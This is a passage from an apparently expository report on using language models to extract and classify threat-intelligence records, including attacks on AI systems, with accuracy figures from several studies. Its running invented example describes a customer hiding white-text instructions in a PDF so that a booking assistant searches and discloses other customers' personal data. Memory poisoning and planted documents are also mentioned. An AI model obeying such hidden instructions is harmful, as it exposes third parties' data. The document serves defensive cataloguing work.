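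The next step is to write the prompt, which specifies and defines the output fields. Each record in a threat catalogue needs at least an actor, a target, a method and an effect. A fixed format lets software reject malformed answers. The format also needs a value for "not stated", since a model that has to fill every field will guess. SentinelOne's prompt tells the model to use only explicit or strongly implied evidence and to enter "None" when there isn't any. If the evidence rule is too strict, the model leaves out facts that a human reader would have inferred.

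A fixed format also loses any information that has no matching field. SentinelOne measured differences in accuracy when it rephrased field names and labels, so catalogue maintainers should test the system again after renaming a field.

The model then lists the actions one by one, staying close to the original wording and keeping the names of tools, files and commands. It shouldn't choose categories yet. *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractor for ATT&CK techniques that works this way. One paragraph of a report described attackers copying an administrator's permissions to a guest account and then running a tool to steal passwords. Without the separate list of actions, the system found the password theft but missed the change of permissions.

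### Attaching a passage to each action

Each record needs the passage that supports it, so that a person can check it without rereading the whole document. The model can supply a quotation, but it may misquote. CTI2TTP uses ordinary software instead. It scores every run of up to five consecutive sentences by how many of the action's words it contains:

overlap = words of the action found in the passage / words in the action

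Sentence 4 contains three of the four words in the action "customer gets refund voucher", and has "get" instead of "gets". If the software treats "get" and "gets" as the same word, the overlap is 4/4, or 1.0. Sentence 1 contains only "customer", so it scores 1/4, or 0.25. CTI2TTP also gives less weight to common words and extra credit for matching phrases of two or three words.

The method takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. It depends on the model keeping the original wording, and may match an action to the wrong passage if the model describes it in entirely different words. This seems rare in practice. In a check of 777 actions from 40 reports, the method matched all but about one to a passage that contained the supporting text.

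Suppose the first run on the Halden report gives these four records:

| Record | Actor | Target | Method | Effect | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Booking assistant | Hides instructions in white text in a PDF | Assistant follows them | Sentences 1–2 |
| 2 | Assistant, following the hidden text | Booking database | Searches other customers' bookings | Access to their records | Sentence 3 |
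| 3 | Assistant, following the hidden text | 40 customers | Puts their names and phone numbers in its reply | Disclosure of personal data | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | Customer | Halden's customers | Not stated | Theft of card details | Sentence 5 |

An expert would also list four actions: the first three, and the refund voucher in sentence 4. The program omitted the voucher and added a theft of card details that the text doesn't support. Three of its four records are right, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the expert's four actions, so recall is also 0.75.

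These scores depend on what counts as one action. If the expert treated the database search and the disclosure as a single action, the program would have found two of three actions, and recall would fall to 0.67. Precision would fall to 0.50 if the scorer also counted the extra record as an error. Sentences with two actions were among the most common causes of disagreement between the experts who labelled CTI2TTP's test reports. These experts also disagreed about methods that the text only implied, and about passages that gave the attacker's goal but not how the attacker achieved it. A team needs written rules for all three cases before it labels a reference set.

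### Checking the records and looking for omissions

The simplest check is whether the quoted passage, names and numbers appear in the document. This catches invented names, a major worry for aCTIon's developers. But record 4 would pass, since sentence 5 mentions card details. Catching it requires a second prompt, in which the model receives only the record and its passage and judges whether the passage supports the record. Rejecting record 4 raises precision in the example to 1.0 and leaves recall at 0.75.

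The second check sometimes rejects correct records, especially when the passage is too short. CTI2TTP's check rejected 24 correct findings across 150 reports. In one case, the passage described a method of running hostile code but omitted that the code was inserted into another program, a detail the technique's definition required.

Finally, the system rereads the document with the list of accepted records and looks for anything missing. In the example, this could recover the voucher and bring recall to 1.0. Each extra pass takes about as much computation as the first and can add false records, so any records it adds need the same checks.

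Repeating the search has limited benefit because the model may miss the same actions each time. Suppose each pass misses 20% of the actions, and half of those are missed every time because they are in an image or rely on unfamiliar jargon. Two passes would then find about 89% of the actions, and a third would add only about one percentage point. A different model, or a person reading a sample of the documents, is more likely than another pass to find the rest.

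### How much each step contributes

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of each of CTI2TTP's main steps by removing them one at a time. They used GPT-4o and 150 threat reports from 2022 to 2025.

| Version of CTI2TTP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 82% | 96% |
| Without the separate list of actions | 77% | 76% |
| Without the attached passages | 73% | 77% |
| Without the final check | 56% | 79% |

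(The scores are for ATT&CK techniques, so they cover both extracting the actions and assigning them to categories.)

The list of actions mainly helps recall, the final check mainly helps precision, and the attached passages help both. For one report, the listed action was only a request to the attackers' server, but in the original sentence the software also sent stolen email addresses there. With the sentence attached, the system detected the theft.

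A final check by itself improves extraction only slightly. When the team added one to a single prompt that covered the whole report, F1 rose from 58.0% to 58.9%, while the complete system reached 87.4%. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found that fixed steps worked better than open-ended reasoning, across a much wider range of security tasks.

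All these steps make CTI2TTP about 20 times as expensive as the single prompt. It makes about 48 model calls per report, which together cost 23 cents and take 92 seconds. The single prompt costs about one cent and takes six seconds. For a catalogue keeper with 1,000 reports a year, the difference is roughly $215, much less than the cost of having people review the results. The sampled reports had about 19 actions each, so a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would need nearly ten minutes per report, or some 160 hours a year.

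The gains also depend on the model. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the older GPT-4o by 65% to 58%, but inside CTI2TTP it scored only 71% to GPT-4o's 87%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse inside the system than with a single prompt because the final check accepted too many wrong answers. Making that check stricter raised Gemini's F1 from 62% to 71%. It looks as if the prompts and settings happened to suit GPT-4o, so a keeper who changes models should expect to adjust them and score the system again on the reference set.

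### Waseda University's pipeline for AI incidents

Tsuchida, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) at Waseda University in Tokyo have built an extractor specifically for AI security. They presented *From Threat Reports to Security Knowledge* on 17 March at a workshop of the software engineering conference SANER in Cyprus. In four phases, a language model extracts threat actions from incident reports, refines them according to their quality, maps them to an established threat framework, and builds structured entries with metadata.

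The extraction phase has a precision of 0.85, so about 15% of the extracted actions are wrong. According to the abstract, refinement further improves "coverage", which probably means the share of the reports' actions that the pipeline finds. The abstract doesn't give the size of this improvement or any figure for recall, and a precision of 0.85 is possible whether the pipeline finds nearly all the actions or only half of them.

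The abstract also doesn't identify the model, the number or source of the incident reports, or who labelled the reference set. It omits the number of labelled actions, so the margin of error on the 0.85 is unknown. The framework is unnamed, but ATLAS is a reasonable guess because Tsuchida had used it in an earlier paper on links between ATLAS, ATT&CK and CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns on ordinary software (Tsuchida, Miyata and colleagues, *Identifying Relationships between Attack Patterns using Large Language Models*).

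The pipeline flags an action as a potentially new threat when it matches no known pattern, but extraction errors will tend to be concentrated among these unmatched actions. Suppose the pipeline extracts 100 actions, 85 of them correct, and five of the correct actions and seven of the 15 incorrect ones match no known pattern. The reviewer then gets 12 candidates for new threats, of which only five are real. Precision is 0.85 overall but about 0.42 for the candidates, which matter most to the catalogue's keeper. The abstract doesn't give the number of actions the pipeline flagged as new or how many of those were confirmed.

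A second AI-specific system leaves more of the work to people. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes an internal platform in which a language model drafts a report on each newly published attack. The draft covers how the attack works, which models it affects, its reported success rate and the skills it requires. Security analysts then correct the draft and compare it with earlier reports. These drafts contain much of what a catalogue entry needs, but someone still has to convert the prose into fields.

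### The systems it builds on

The oldest extractors used rules. TTPDrill (2017) analyses the grammar of each sentence and matches verbs and objects to a hand-made list of threat actions. Its grammar analysis easily fails on security writing, because file names and web addresses contain dots and slashes that look like punctuation. Later systems such as EXTRACTOR (2021) and LADDER (2023) used language models much smaller than today's, trained on sentences that people had labelled.

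aCTIon, in 2023, was among the first to give the job to a large general-purpose model. One part of it extracts entities, such as malware and victims, and the relations between them, while another extracts attack patterns. To discourage invention, its developers put a definition of each kind of entity in the prompt and told the model to use only the supplied text. They also had the model answer a differently worded question about the same task to see whether its answers agreed. Most of these precautions survive in newer systems.

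*CTINexus* (Cheng, Bajaber and colleagues, 2025) stores its results as a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as attackers and software and whose links are the relations between them. The graph is built from triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "APT35, use, Hyperscrape", which links a group of Iranian hackers to a tool for stealing email. CTINexus extracts all of a report's triplets with one prompt. Asking about every pair of entities separately would take *N*(*N* − 1)/2 questions for *N* entities, or 190 for a report with 20 entities.

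The prompt includes earlier reports with their correct triplets as examples. CTINexus chooses the reports most similar to the new one and places the closest match last. With one example, precision was 94% and recall was 77%. A second example raised recall to 82% with almost no loss of precision. With four examples, recall reached 84%, but precision fell to 90%. CTINexus uses two examples, though people maintaining a threat catalogue might reasonably prefer four because recall matters more to them.

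A single triplet is a poor fit for many attacks on AI. "Customer, deceive, assistant" is a correct triplet for the Halden incident, but it omits the hidden text, which is the part a catalogue needs. Several linked triplets could represent the whole attack if the system extracts all of them and the links between them.

Researchers have since applied knowledge graphs to AI security. *A domain specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security* (2026) uses one to recommend defences against attacks, and supports each recommendation with quotations. Its first choice was correct for 39% of the test attacks, about 20 percentage points better than the best text-only method. This is a useful improvement, but people still need the quotations to check the recommendations, because most first choices were wrong.

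### Rules, fine-tuned models and prompted models

The three main ways to build an extractor today are writing rules, fine-tuning a model (training it further on labelled examples), and prompting a large model that has not been trained for the task. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) found that prompting has been the most widely used technique for applying language models to security in recent years.

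| Method | System | F1 and what it measures | Labelled data for building it | Model cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | TTPDrill | 7% (techniques) | None, but a hand-made list of actions | None |
| Fine-tuned model | LADDER | 71% (entities) | A large set of labelled text | Training, then running a small model |
| Fine-tuned models | Lekssays and colleagues | 84% to 95% (four tasks) | 141 reports | Training, then running the models |
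| One prompt, no examples | GPT-4o | 58% (techniques) | None | 1 cent |
| One prompt with examples | CTINexus, with GPT-4 | 88% (triplets), 90% (entities) | A small pool of labelled reports, two per prompt | 4 cents |
| Several prompts | CTI2TTP, with GPT-4o | 87% (techniques) | None | 23 cents |

The rows measure different tasks, so only those with the same label are comparable. CTINexus and CTI2TTP also report their own runs of the older systems, on reference sets they made. TTPDrill's 7% is so low that it probably reflects a poor match between its old list of actions and the modern test, as well as the weakness of rule-based extraction.

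The third row comes from Lekssays, Sencar and Yu (2026), *From Text to Actionable Intelligence*. They fine-tuned models to produce records in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data, and labelled 4,011 entities and 2,075 relations for the purpose. Their models beat the prompted models and earlier methods they tested by 2% to 25%, depending on the task. Someone who needs the same fields from thousands of similar reports may well get better results from a fine-tuned model than from a large prompted one.

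Fine-tuning is poorly suited to a threat catalogue, though, because the threats keep changing. LADDER scored 75% in its developers' test and 71% on CTINexus's newer reports, even after it was retrained with some of the new material. Nguyen and colleagues found that fine-tuned extractors performed poorly on rare techniques because their training data contained so few examples. New threats, by definition, also have few examples. With a prompted model, the catalogue's keeper can add a field or a definition by editing the prompt.

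CTINexus gives some direct evidence of this flexibility. Switching it from its usual entity types to STIX's, by changing the definitions and examples in the prompt, lowered F1 only from 88% to 86%, though the second figure comes from just ten reports.

Rules are still best for extracting anything with a fixed format. A short pattern can find every CVE number or date in a document with very little computation, and it won't return any that aren't there. A sensible extractor for AI threats would use rules for identifiers and a prompted model for the actions. It would still need a reference set for testing.

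In SentinelOne's study, its analysts took an average of 41 minutes per report to extract internet addresses and file fingerprints and describe how attackers had used them. Language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, took about 3.3 minutes, but their output was somewhat less accurate and complete. The models' time does not include a person checking the output.

Even so, few professionals seem to use these tools when they write up attacks. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda et al., 2026) surveyed 18 people who produce threat intelligence at five organisations, and only three used large language models for it. It also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on raw evidence such as logs from infected computers. The models recovered only a fraction of the signs of attack and did poorly at tying their claims to the evidence. Extraction from published reports works better partly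 because an analyst has already picked out what matters and explained it.

### Why research papers are harder

Every accuracy figure above was measured on threat reports or incident reports. Cheng and colleagues warn that CTI2TTP would need new labelled data before anyone could rely on it even for closely related documents, such as malware write-ups. A catalogue of attacks on AI depends heavily on research papers, which differ from threat reports much more than malware write-ups do.

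A paper's results are often in tables. A cell containing "64" can't be interpreted without its row, column and caption, which may say whether it is the percentage of attacks that succeeded or that a filter stopped. Converting the page to plain text can separate the number from all three. SentinelOne found that some models missed items in threat reports whose tables put several values in one row, and papers have far denser tables. The cleaning step can help by rewriting each cell as a sentence, such as "attack A succeeded in 64% of attempts against model B", but tables with merged cells or two levels of headings will still cause errors.

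Papers also contain conditional claims. An invented example is "Planting five documents makes the assistant recommend the attacker's product in 70% of trials, provided the attacker knows which search model it uses." A record that reads "planted documents succeed 70% of the time" omits the condition, so a reader would overestimate the threat. The condition is often in a different sentence from the result. The attacker's access may appear on page 3 and the success rate on page 9, so a single passage of five sentences can't support the whole record. The format needs a field for conditions and room for several passages.

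The third difficulty is that papers describe many attacks that their own researchers never tested. A section on earlier work may list twenty, and a discussion of future risks may suggest several more that nobody has attempted. An extractor that treats all of them as findings will record attacks the paper only mentions as its own results. If one team tests an attack and ten later papers mention it, the attack will appear to have eleven sources of evidence when it has one. Its date of first public evidence will also be wrong if the extractor uses the year of a citing paper.

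Each record from a paper should therefore have a status: tested here, tested without success, cited from elsewhere, or only proposed. For a cited attack, the extractor should save the reference so that the collector can fetch the original paper. Proposed attacks are also worth keeping because someone may test them later. The status can be hard to assign because a sentence such as "attackers can hide instructions in calendar invitations" could introduce the paper's own experiment or summarise somebody else's. The model's input must include the section heading and any citation next to the sentence, which is another reason not to split a paper into small pieces.

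Incident reports avoid some of these difficulties only because they contain less information. When Foundjem and colleagues recorded what each attacker knew about the target system, they had to enter "N/A" for at least six of their twelve cases from the AI Incident Database. Papers normally state what the attacker knew, because other researchers couldn't judge or repeat the experiment without it.

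## Assigning threats to categories and recognising new ones

Extraction produces a list of plain statements, and mapping assigns each of them to categories. One threat often needs several labels. In the invented Halden Travel report, a customer hid instructions in a PDF, and the booking assistant then disclosed other people's phone numbers. ATLAS has one entry for the method, indirect prompt injection, and another for the result, data leakage from a language model. The threat needs both labels because either one alone would leave out part of the attack.

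Real reports combine techniques in the same way. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 reports of break-ins. Of the sentences that described any ATT&CK technique, 40% described at least two, and the maximum was nine.

Some taxonomies make it awkward to give a threat more than one label. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) places each of 40 techniques under a single attacker objective, while warning that a technique often serves several. It lists direct prompt injection under "Goal Hijacking", so software that infers the objective from the technique will record goal hijacking even when the attacker used prompt injection to steal data. It's safer to map the technique and the objective separately.

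### The usual procedure

Most systems first narrow the choice to the five or ten categories most similar to the threat. They convert the threat and each category's definition into vectors, then rank the categories by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Foundjem and colleagues used the same measure to search for incidents.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the numbers measure how much a text is about instructions, outside documents and private data.

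| Text | Instructions | Outside documents | Private data | Similarity to the Halden threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Halden threat | 2 | 1 | 2 | |
| Indirect prompt injection | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Data leakage | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Training data poisoning | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |

For indirect prompt injection, **a** · **b** is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Both vectors have a length of 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. Data leakage scores 6/(3 × 2.24), which is also 0.89. The two categories overlap, since both concern a model that handles something it shouldn't, and the scores are not enough to tell whether the threat belongs in one or both. A program that took only the highest score would choose data leakage by less than 0.01 and drop indirect prompt injection.

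A language model then receives the threat, its supporting passage and the full definitions of the candidate categories. It selects every category that applies and gives a reason for each. Here it should select injection, because the instructions arrived in a document, and leakage, because the reply contained other customers' details. It should reject training data poisoning, because nobody trained a model on the PDF. If no definition matches, it should be able to answer "none fits".

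The reasons help a reviewer catch labels that rest on a single word. In one of Ryan and colleagues' examples, attackers "staged" ransomware on each computer, meaning they put it there ready to run. Gemma 3 chose "Data Staged", a technique in which attackers gather files before stealing them.

A small catalogue may not need the similarity search. If each of ATLAS's roughly 170 definitions has 100 words, the whole set comes to about 17,000 words, which fits in one prompt for current models. Including every definition costs more per threat but removes the risk that the search leaves out the right category.

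### Retrieval when the words differ

Similarity search works worst when two texts describe the same thing in different words, as reports and catalogues usually do. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,860 questions that draw on CVE records, lists of weaknesses and attack patterns, ATT&CK, and threat reports from 35 sources. Ten language models answered from memory, then with plain similarity search, and then with a search adapted to the task.

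Matching one catalogue to another was fairly easy. When a model rewrote a general attack pattern in ATT&CK's vocabulary before searching, the average score for finding the matching technique rose from 0.69 to 0.98. Matching passages from reports was much harder. The correct entry ranked 6.5 on average, but a typical search passes only the top five entries to the model. The hit rate was still 79%, so a minority of the correct entries probably ranked very far down.

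A poor search can make a model classify threats less accurately than it would without one. GPT-5 identified the ATT&CK techniques in report passages with an F1 of 0.83 without search, but only 0.74 with a plain search, because it copied wrongly retrieved entries into its answers. Splitting each passage into single behaviours and searching for each one separately raised its F1 to 0.90. Averaged over all ten models, this method raised F1 by less, from 0.54 with a plain search to 0.60.

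Cheng and colleagues also say that splitting raised precision from 34.2% to 71.8%. These figures probably describe the retrieved entries rather than the final answers, because answers with a precision of 34.2% can't have an F1 above about 0.51 even with perfect recall, and the models averaged 0.54.

General-purpose improvements to the search, such as reordering the results with a second model, helped less than splitting the passages. Even with splitting, GPT-4o's hit rate was 89% but its F1 was only 0.66, so it often gave a partly wrong answer even when the search had returned the right entry. A catalogue maintainer whose extractor already lists actions one by one gets most of the benefit of splitting without extra work.

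Labelled examples can also improve the search. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* describes a classifier trained on 1,207 CVEs that experts had mapped by hand. Its top five results included roughly twice as many of the correct techniques as those from plain similarity. This approach will be hard to copy for attacks on AI because ATLAS has only 57 case studies.

### Why scores range from 0.22 to 0.97

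In one of the hardest tests, Ryan and colleagues had seven open-weight models label each sentence with any of 211 ATT&CK techniques or none. The best F1 was 0.22 without retrieval and 0.32 when the model also received the five most relevant passages from ATT&CK's documentation. The gain was mostly in recall, but the two runs used different models and prompts. Larger models did better, while changes to the prompt made little difference.

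Those models are well behind the current frontier, and the researchers compressed them to run on cheaper hardware. The test was also unusually strict. A single sentence rarely contains enough context, and 27 of the 114 techniques the annotators used appeared only once. Ryan and colleagues point out that earlier tools that scored 0.79 to 0.97 mostly had an easier task, such as choosing among the 50 most common techniques or finding each technique once per report.

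Vasan and colleagues tested three newer models on 45 reports from sandboxes, isolated systems that run suspicious software and record what it does. The F1 for techniques was 0.71. All three models missed masquerading, in which malware imitates a legitimate file, although experts had found it in 21 of the reports. For ten techniques, every model missed some real cases and flagged others that weren't there. The models had evidently learned about these techniques, but they couldn't reliably determine whether a report contained enough evidence of one.

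| Test | Task | Categories | "None" allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Label each sentence of a report | 211 | Yes | F1 of 0.22, or 0.32 with retrieval |
| CTIConnect | List the techniques in a passage | All of ATT&CK | Not tested | F1 of 0.60 on average, 0.90 for GPT-5 |
| Vasan and colleagues | List the techniques in a sandbox report | All of ATT&CK | Not tested | F1 of 0.71 |
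| Niloy | Choose one label for an incident summary | 5 | No | Accuracy of 97% |

### How far the 97% result carries over

The highest figure comes from Niloy (2026), in *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs*, a study of attacks on the open-source packages that other software depends on. He collected 999 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and sorted them into five categories:

- typosquatting, in which a package's name imitates a popular one
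- Trojan Source, in which invisible characters make code run differently from how it reads
- malicious builds, in which harmful code runs during installation
- pipeline poisoning, an attack on the automated systems that build and test software
- dependency confusion, in which a public package has the same name as a company's private one

GPT-4 chose the right category for 97.0% of the incidents, compared with 82.3% for the best simple classifier, which looks only at the words in each summary. GPT-4's advantage was clearest where categories share vocabulary. One word-based classifier confused malicious builds with pipeline poisoning 51 times, while GPT-4's near-perfect precision on both implies that it did so at most once. This is good evidence that a language model can separate a few related categories when the descriptions are clear.

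GPT-4's result is weaker evidence for Niloy's explanation that it did well because the prompt defined each category. The prompt printed in the paper contains only the categories' names, so GPT-4 must have learned what typosquatting was in training. Its training couldn't be expected to cover a technique that MITRE added to ATLAS last month. Niloy also compares GPT-4 with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model that scored 65.7%. He writes in one place that Mistral received the same prompt and in another that it lacked the taxonomy. GPT-4 was tested with only one prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

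The small number of categories probably helped a lot. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of choosing each incorrect category over the correct one, independently of the others. It would classify 96% of threats correctly with four incorrect categories, but only 18% with 169, as in ATLAS. This exaggerates the problem, because most of the 169 would be obviously irrelevant to any given threat. But the rest would often be similar to each other, such as two ways of planting instructions for an agent.

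The cases were also clear, because each summary explains how the attack worked, so somebody had already done much of the extraction. Trojan Source, the easiest category, was so recognisable from its vocabulary that the word-based classifier found 197 of 198 cases, while GPT-4 found about 188. The categories were nearly equal in size too, whereas in Ryan and colleagues' data the most common technique appeared 229 times as often as the rarest.

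GPT-4 may have remembered some of the incidents, since the most famous ones happened before its release in 2023 and have been written about extensively. Comparing its accuracy on incidents from before and after its training cut-off would show how much this helped, but Niloy doesn't do this. In CTIConnect, scores on older and newer questions mostly differed by no more than two percentage points. This is mildly reassuring, although the researchers split the questions at their median date, not at the models' training cut-offs.

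Attacks on AI also have less settled names than attacks on software packages. A report's wording may point to a different category from its content, as the four names for EchoLeak's method show. The 97% therefore suggests that a model could sort AI threats into a few broad, familiar groups, but it gives little idea of how well the same model would choose among 170 techniques.

### Mapping AI incidents

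No published study appears to have scored a language model's mapping of reports to ATLAS against expert labels. Foundjem and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare threats with ATLAS, but their main findings are gaps in the catalogue and don't include a mapping score. The abstract of the Waseda pipeline paper describes the mapping as effective but gives no figure.

A catalogue's maintainers could test how well a model classifies threats by using ATLAS's case studies, which already list the techniques that MITRE's staff assigned. The test should use only case studies published after the model's training cutoff, because the model may have memorised the answers to older ones.

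The best-documented system in regular use labels AI incidents by harm and risk rather than by attack technique. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* presents a language model's classification of 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of this classification, in which two reviewers and eight models each labelled ten incidents for severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, and the broad and narrow type of risk.

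Four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on the AI Act's risk levels less often than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the prompt. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the level of agreement between the two reviewers on every taxonomy. But the team tuned and tested the prompt on the same ten incidents, and with so few, one changed label moves an agreement rate by ten percentage points. The team plans a larger test with separate incidents.

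The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Timeline* states that its tool agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This comparison favours the model, because experts can agree with the consensus more often than with each other. Suppose two experts agree on six incidents out of ten, then discuss the other four and settle two in favour of each. Each expert's original labels match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches the consensus on seven would score higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but lower than either expert's agreement with the consensus. A fairer test would compare the model and a third expert with the same consensus.

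### Why experts disagree

Experts can disagree about how to classify a threat because a report leaves something out, a definition is vague, or they draw the line between evidence and inference in different places. One sentence in Ryan and colleagues' data states only that investigators were confident the malware arrived by email. The annotators labelled it "Phishing", and a model that answered "none" lost a point. A strict reader could defend the model's answer, since the sentence doesn't mention a deceptive message. Closely related categories cause similar disputes, and deciding whether a more specific one applies often takes judgement.

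Simple agreement rates make experts look more consistent than they are, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two experts decide whether each of 100 threats involves data leakage. They both answer yes for 20 and no for 60, and they disagree on the other 20, so their observed agreement is 0.80. If each answers yes 30% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

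By a common scale, 0.52 is "moderate". Ryan and colleagues reached an average of 0.68 after relabelling 981 sentences and meeting to settle disputes, but 49 of their 114 techniques still fell short of their target of 0.7. In the MIT pilot, the reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels and only 0.31 on the severity of harm. (Those two figures come from a weighted form of kappa, which gives partial credit for adjacent levels on a scale.)

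Niloy labelled 50 incidents, then labelled them again three days later, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 1.00. This shows that he was consistent, but another expert might have drawn the category boundaries elsewhere.

Disagreement between experts makes accuracy scores harder to interpret. If a second expert would match the reference labels 80% of the time, a model that scores 80% is doing about as well as that expert. A model that scores 90% may be better, or it may just reproduce the first expert's habits. A gap of two or three points between models means little when experts differ on far more cases than that. But disagreement can't account for every low score, since better labels would hardly make an F1 of 0.22 acceptable.

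A keeper should have at least two experts label part of the reference set independently, and publish how closely they agree on each category. Low agreement on a category usually means its definition needs work. Reviewers should check the labels in that category first.

### Three ways to find unmatched threats

A mapper can also help find new threats. The simplest method is to flag any threat whose best match scores below a similarity threshold, say 0.70. This takes little compute, but wording can easily distort the scores. A familiar attack described in unusual words can fall below the threshold, while a new attack described in familiar words can score well above it. In CTIConnect, the most similar entry for a report passage scored on average 0.31 higher than the correct one. A high best score therefore doesn't show that the threat belongs in that category, or in any other.

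Clustering groups similar threats. For example, software could link every pair of threats with a similarity above 0.80 and send a reviewer any group of three or more that is far from all the category definitions. Clustering can also divide an overcrowded category, such as Huwyler's "Misuse" domain. But a threat that has appeared in only one paper can't form a group, so clustering tends to find new threats late. Some groups will also reflect a shared product or one company's writing style.

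The third option is to rely on the language model's own judgement that no category fits. A passage may fit none because it describes no attack, or because it describes one the catalogue lacks. Ryan and colleagues included 795 sentences that describe no technique, such as background remarks. The catalogue's keeper wants to discard sentences like these, but needs to see passages that describe new attacks. The prompt should therefore ask the model first whether the passage describes an attack, and then whether any definition covers it.

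Models differ greatly in how often they answer "none". The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models in that test found at most 4% of the techniques, so using its "none" answers to detect new threats would flag nearly everything as new. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 assigned more than twice as many labels as the annotators did, and would probably force most new threats into an existing category. In another case, Llama 3.1 labelled a general remark about avoiding detection as a technique for hijacking a program's execution, apparently because the sentence contained the words "evade" and "execution".

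A second model can check whether the evidence supports each label, but its overall score may be high even if it performs poorly on the rare cases that matter. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) tested four models as judges of ATT&CK labels in 25 samples, with "unsupported" as one of three possible verdicts. Their micro-F1 ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, but their macro-F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. An unsupported label doesn't necessarily mean the threat is new, since the right category may exist elsewhere in the catalogue.

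### Why most alarms are false

New threats are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, as filters for AI-related CVE records can. Suppose 20 of 1,000 extracted threats are new to the catalogue. A detector that flags 90% of new threats (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of known ones unflagged (its specificity) would flag 18 new threats and 49 known ones.

| | Flagged as new | Not flagged | Total |
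|---|---|---|---|
| New threats | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Known threats | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, a precision of 27%. Overall accuracy would hide this. The detector classifies 94.9% of the threats correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify about 98% correctly.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help the reviewer, because only 20 of 69 alarms would be real. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms from 49 to about ten, so about 64% of the alarms would be real. To reduce wasted checks, a keeper should therefore focus on known threats that the detector fails to recognise, for instance by adding alternative names to the definitions.

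The detector is still worth having at 27% because it saves so much reading. At ten minutes per threat, reading all 1,000 threats would take 167 hours, while reading the 67 alarms takes about 11. Many false alarms can also be useful, because they show where a definition omits a common name or variant.

Combining detectors involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. If two detectors with these error rates made independent mistakes, flagging only the threats that both picked out would catch about 16 of the 20 new threats, with two or three false alarms. Flagging whatever either picked out would catch nearly all 20 but raise about 96 false alarms. In practice, the same odd wording often causes errors in both detectors, so the gains would be smaller. Flagging whatever either picks out is the better choice, since misses usually harm a catalogue more than false alarms do.

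### New threats hidden in old categories

The opposite error, putting a new threat in an existing category, is harder to notice. Niloy's prompt requires exactly one of five labels, so GPT-4 would have to file a new kind of attack under one of them. This would hardly change the accuracy score. If a model labels 97% of 980 known threats correctly and gets all 20 new ones wrong, its accuracy is still 95%. Even that small drop could disappear if the experts who made the reference set had to choose from the same five labels, because the model's forced choices could match theirs and be counted as correct. Coverage would be 100%, as it was when Guru and colleagues mapped GTG-1002 to ATT&CK.

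These mistakes can also reinforce each other. Many systems use previously labelled threats as examples for the model. If someone files the first case of memory poisoning under prompt injection, that case becomes an example of prompt injection, and the next one looks like a better match. After a few months the category contains a group of misfiled attacks, all with high similarity scores.

Allowing "none fits" reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because many new attacks partly fit an old category. The prompt can therefore tell the mapper to state what the chosen definition leaves out. For the Halden PDF the answer would be "nothing important". For memory poisoning it might be "the instructions remain after the conversation ends and affect later users". A reviewer who saw that remark on several threats would have good reason to consider a new category. The keeper should also check a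 random sample of the threats that the mapper matched with confidence, since nothing else will flag them for review.

Old versions of a catalogue allow a realistic test of the mapper. For example, a keeper can take a version of ATLAS from before September 2025, run the mapper on later reports of the agent attacks that MITRE added that month, and count how many it flags as unmatched. The keeper can then check the results against the current catalogue. The model has to work only from the old definitions, and its training data should end before MITRE published the new ones, or it may recognise the attacks by their later names.

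## Merging reports, rejecting false ones and grading the evidence

The extractor and the mapper process each document separately, so four documents about EchoLeak produce four sets of records. Before publishing, the keeper has to merge these into one catalogue entry with four sources, check that its claims are true and decide how strong the evidence is.

Several examples below concern PHP2Shell, the nickname for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. PHP's developers released patches on 21 October 2026. The flaws affect ordinary web servers, so they don't belong in a catalogue of attacks on AI. But the reports about them included duplicates, fakes and a retraction within about a week.

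### Joining reports of the same threat

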